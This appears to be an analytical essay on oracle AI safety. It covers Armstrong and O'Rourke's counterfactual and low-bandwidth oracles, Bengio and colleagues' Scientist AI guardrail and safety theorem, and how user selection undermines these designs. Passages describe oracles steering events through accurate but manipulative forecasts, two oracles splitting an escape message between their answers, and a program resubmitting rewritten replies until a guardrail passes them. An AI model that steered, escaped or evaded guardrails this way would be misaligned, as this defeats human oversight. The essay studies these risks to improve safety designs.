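Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. Suppose a company would make a profit of 6 if nobody read the forecast. If people read it, the profit is 70% of that figure plus 60% of the forecast, so a forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The network's error fell to zero in erasures but not when people read the forecasts, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody read them. The only forecast that would come true after people read it is 10.5, since 0.7 ×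 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The design removes the oracle's incentive to give self-fulfilling forecasts like this one.

An erasure leaves the user without an answer, and Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking another oracle for one. If the first oracle predicts that people will consult a second one after an erasure, its forecast will include the effect of the second oracle's answer.

Extending their profit example shows how much damage this does. If people will read a forecast of 6 from the second oracle, the profit will be 7.8, so the first oracle should forecast 7.8. Suppose people always keep asking until an answer gets through, and all the oracles expect this and give the same forecast. That forecast must equal 4.2 plus 0.6 times itself, which makes it 10.5. The forecast is again self-fulfilling, even though no oracle gains anything by influencing the reader.

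The rules of Armstrong's contest therefore allow one run per episode, and entrants must justify using several oracles on the same problem. Discussing a related danger, a commenter suggested that after a forecast that looks N days ahead is erased, people should stop using oracles for N days, but a user with a deadline would find that rule hard to follow.

Even without an erasure, a shareholder who wants a high profit could exploit the design by publishing each forecast and then asking a fresh oracle that knows what is already public. If investors always react to the latest forecast in the same way, the forecasts will be 6, 7.8, 8.9, 9.5 and 9.9, and will keep rising towards 10.5. Each forecast correctly predicts what the profit would be if nobody read it. By continuing to ask, the shareholder raises the profit from 7.8 to nearly 10.5.

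The design protects against plain resampling. A proper scoring rule rewards one best estimate, so a well-trained oracle would give the same number every time as long as the world hadn't changed.

### A list of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, can only choose from a list of answers that people already consider safe. The shortest useful list is "yes" and "no". People always read the answer, and the oracle's reward can depend on what happens afterwards, so this oracle may well have an incentive to influence events through its answers. Its safety therefore depends on leaving every dangerous answer off the list. One way to do this is to estimate the length of the shortest message that could let the oracle escape and allow only shorter ones.

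Answers that are safe individually can be dangerous in combination. Suppose people trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 messages, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. The 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs cover every answer, but a pair may be unsafe even if each message is safe. If neither oracle is rewarded until both have answered, each could supply half of a message that leads to their release. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend checking and rewarding the first half before asking for the second. They also want each oracle to care only about the reward for its next answer, so that it gains nothing from a plan that takes several answers.

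These precautions remove the oracles' reason to coordinate, but the user can still coordinate their answers. Suppose a burglar wants a six-digit alarm code and has access to an oracle that can correctly answer questions about it. Twenty questions such as "Is the code above 500,000?" are enough, because 20 yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. No single answer is dangerous, and the oracle doesn't need to plan anything because the burglar plans the questions.

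Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that the list of allowed answers also helps to define the question, so whoever writes it has some control over the result. A list of Greek gods would have passed any safety check, but Apollo could not have used it to tell Xenophon to stay at home.

Armstrong and O'Rourke prefer questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not people hear it. The worst questions for this design are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it, such as which share will rise most. These questions are the most useful to someone who already owns the share.

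For questions without a clear right answer, the reward can depend on people's opinions. To find a promising research project, a funder could pay for the oracle's choice and a random one, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice seems. Armstrong and O'Rourke allow this judgment to be entirely subjective. The oracle would then gain by picking projects that appeal to the judge, which is the problem OpenAI had with thumbs-up ratings.

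### The Scientist AI

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to make an oracle safe even if it has goals, while Bengio and colleagues try to train one that is very unlikely to develop them. They attribute most claims in the training data to a source. For example, they might record that a brochure described a cellar as dry, and the predictor has to estimate separately whether the cellar is dry. They want the predictor to explain what people write, including attempts to persuade, without learning to imitate it.

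The central requirement is consequence-invariance. Training moves the predictor's answers towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for a fixed set of data, and nothing in the process may reward, penalise or rank a version of the predictor for what its answers cause or what developers expect them to cause. Developers therefore may not choose between two saved versions by checking which did better after release, or use a thumbs-up signal like ChatGPT's.

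Accuracy alone would not prevent manipulation, as an example from Bengio and colleagues shows. A marker on a number line starts at 0 and moves one step left or right each turn. A predictor publishes the probability that the next step will be to the right. Publishing any forecast between 25% and 75% makes that the true probability, so every forecast in this range is correct. A predictor with a hidden aim could forecast 75% whenever the marker was left of +10 and 25% whenever it was right of +10, which would steer the marker towards +10 using only accurate forecasts.

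Consequence-invariance rules this out by requiring the predictor to treat futures alike if they were equally likely beforehand and the past doesn't distinguish them. Left and right are mirror images in this example, so any pull towards +10 on one side must come with an equal pull towards −10 on the other. At 0 the predictor must forecast 50%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the predictor could still pull the marker towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

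They also add a guardrail against a harmful event that people describe in words, for example that the system has copied itself to an outside server. Before the software releases an answer, it asks the predictor how likely the event is if the answer is released and if it is withheld. The software withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the event's predicted log-odds, the natural logarithm of its odds, by a set amount or more. Doubling a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, for instance, raises the log-odds by about 0.69.

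The safety theorem concerns the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, even with the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of the harm by more than an overall limit, compared with never answering at all. The theorem states that

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

Bengio and colleagues group untrained, randomly initialised predictors by roughly how far their answers are from the Bayesian ones overall. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and C is the most that training can multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly. Researchers could refute a proposed value of R by finding too many dangerous predictors, but failing to find them wouldn't prove the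 value right.

The reason to expect a tiny R is that the harms in question require many errors that all favour the same outcome, or some very large ones. Bengio and colleagues imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot and a harm that requires 100 wrongly approved replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given one of these errors, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues stress that the 1% is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

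C should be small for a related reason. To hit such an improbable target reliably, a search needs some signal that it is getting closer, and consequence-invariant training doesn't provide one.

### Coordination by the selector

A selector does get such a signal, because anyone who reads two answers can tell which is closer to what they want, keep it and continue from there. This suggests that a selector could supply the coordination that training leaves out, although this is an inference from the premises of Bengio and colleagues' argument, not one of their results.

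Suppose a program rewrites every chatbot reply that the guardrail rejects and submits it again. If each harmful rewrite has an independent 1% chance of passing, the program needs 100 attempts per reply on average, or about a million for all 10,000 replies. The probability that all 10,000 would pass on the first try is 10^−20,000, but because the program can retry each reply separately, getting them all through takes a large but feasible amount of work. The program could be an AI agent, since LawZero proposes to use the Scientist AI to check the actions of other AI systems.

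This would probably be harder in practice. The 1% in the original example is the share of predictors that make a given error, not the rate at which one predictor errs across many rewrites. A very accurate predictor might have hardly any errors to find. It would also tend to judge similar replies alike, so most paraphrases of a rejected reply would fail too. And although the predictor has no memory, the software around it can include earlier queries in the question, so the guardrail could take into account that this is the ninetieth version of the same reply.

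But a selector can raise the risk of harm even when the predictor makes no errors. Suppose the guardrail releases any answer that raises the log-odds of a harm by less than 0.01, and the increases add up. After 500 answers, a risk of 1 in 1,000 could grow to almost 13%. Bengio and colleagues recognise that individually acceptable answers could combine like this even if they came from a perfect predictor. They therefore also need to assume that a perfect predictor with the guardrail would stay within the overall limit. One of their suggestions is to divide the permitted risk among the answers, much as alpha spending divides a permitted 5% false-positive rate among several looks at the data.

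The theorem might then offer no reassurance about a world where many people keep only the answers they like, though this is again an inference. If their selection would push even the perfect predictor over the limit, that predictor would count as dangerous by the theorem's definition, and predictors very close to it probably would too. R would then be large, and the bound, though still true, would be useless.

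Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from deliberate misuse and harm from the predictor's honest, uncoordinated mistakes. The second exclusion also doesn't clearly cover an official who keeps asking until they get a convenient forecast, because the official may not be exploiting any mistake.

The premises restrict some kinds of selection. Whenever the software around the predictor chooses among candidate answers, it must follow explicit, audited criteria, such as calibration on the training data or a lower predicted risk of harm. In the example of the marker on the number line, every forecast from 25% to 75% is correct, so choosing which one to publish requires a criterion other than accuracy. Someone free to publish 75% every time would move the marker about 50 steps to the right in 100 turns. If they published 50% every time, the marker would usually end within 10 steps of where it started.

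An instruction to "choose the forecast that saves us the cost of a ferry" would presumably fail an audit. But the requirement applies to the software, and the official chooses after the software has released its answers. A registered query plan would extend the same idea to the official.

### Resampling a probability

Because the Scientist AI returns a probability, someone who repeats a question to get a preferred answer can exploit only the small variation from sampling explanations. Suppose half of the explanations imply a 10% chance that the bridge will open by June and the other half imply 50%. With 25 explanations per answer, the answers average 30% with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, and the highest of 100 answers is about 40% on average. With 400 explanations per answer, the highest is about 32.5% on average. Developers can therefore make resampling nearly useless by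 sampling more explanations for each answer, which takes more computation.

The official can still get a preferred answer by changing the question, because the predictor estimates the probability of a statement given some context, and the official can choose the context. For example, the predictor might put the chance of a June opening at 30% overall but 55% if the steel arrives on time. Both answers are honest, but the official can tell the council that the AI's estimate was 55% and leave out the condition.

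### Tools, agents and the people who choose

People once presented the user's freedom to choose as a main advantage of AI that doesn't act. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, for neglecting the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI. Both kinds calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but an agent carries the action out, while a tool displays it along with the alternatives. The criticism, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, uses Google Maps as its example of a tool. A driver who dislikes the suggested route "for whatever reason" can change the settings and look at another.

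*Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI asked to prevent human suffering. The AI comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent might carry out the first plan, but with a tool, a person would get to reject it.

Selection is the safety mechanism here, and it works well if the person choosing also bears the consequences. A driver following a map has reason to reject a bad route because it would make them late. A taxi driver paid by the mile may instead reject a route because it is short. The taxi driver could adjust the settings until the map recommends a long detour, then show the passenger the screen to justify it.

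According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky that a tool AI would not be trivial to build and that it was not obvious that people should or would develop general AI this way. Gwern went further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, arguing that agents would outcompete tools, partly because they are faster. If a person's approval takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can at most double the pace. Gwern also argues that a system learns better if it can choose its own data and experiments. Most leading systems now work as agents, as Gwern predicted, whereas Karnofsky had expected tools to be the normal form of general AI.

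Gwern's history of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help, shows how the value of a human selector can change. At first, grandmasters chose most moves themselves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players relied mostly on the computer but still contributed a great deal by picking among its suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong move.

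Once human choices add little, people have a reason to let a program pick instead, and the oracle becomes part of an agent.

### What the defenders of oracles get right

People also select among human sources. A lawyer can consult ten experts and call only the one who agrees, and a student can cite only the convenient books in a library. People do the selecting, and banning oracles wouldn't stop them, though selecting takes less effort and is harder to notice with an oracle than with experts. Selection isn't a reason to prefer agents either, because a user can run an agent ten times and keep the best run, and may have to deal with the agent's own goals too.

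Filters on individual answers also remain useful. If a filter almost never releases instructions for a nerve agent, even someone who asks 1,000 times is unlikely to get them. This reasoning applies to answers that are dangerous in themselves. A filter that checks each sentence for truth is much less help to a house buyer who reads the one description in a hundred that omits the damp cellar, because the filter would pass that description.

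The strongest defence of the safety claim is that it was only ever about the AI's own goals. Bengio and colleagues say so explicitly, and selection by users doesn't refute their case. If they are right, they have removed a serious danger, because an oracle that shaped its answers for its own ends could mislead everyone who consulted it, including people who asked once and published everything, and a complete query log might not expose it. But even if an oracle doesn't steer events itself, it is a mistake to conclude that using it doesn't steer them, since users can choose which answers to keep.

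*Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) warned that an oracle could give its owners great power. Selection adds to that power, because owners can question the oracle in private, read every answer and publish only the ones that help them. Making the oracle more honest may increase this advantage, since people will have more reason to believe what the owners publish. Outsiders can reduce it if they can question the same oracle themselves or read a log that the owners can't edit.
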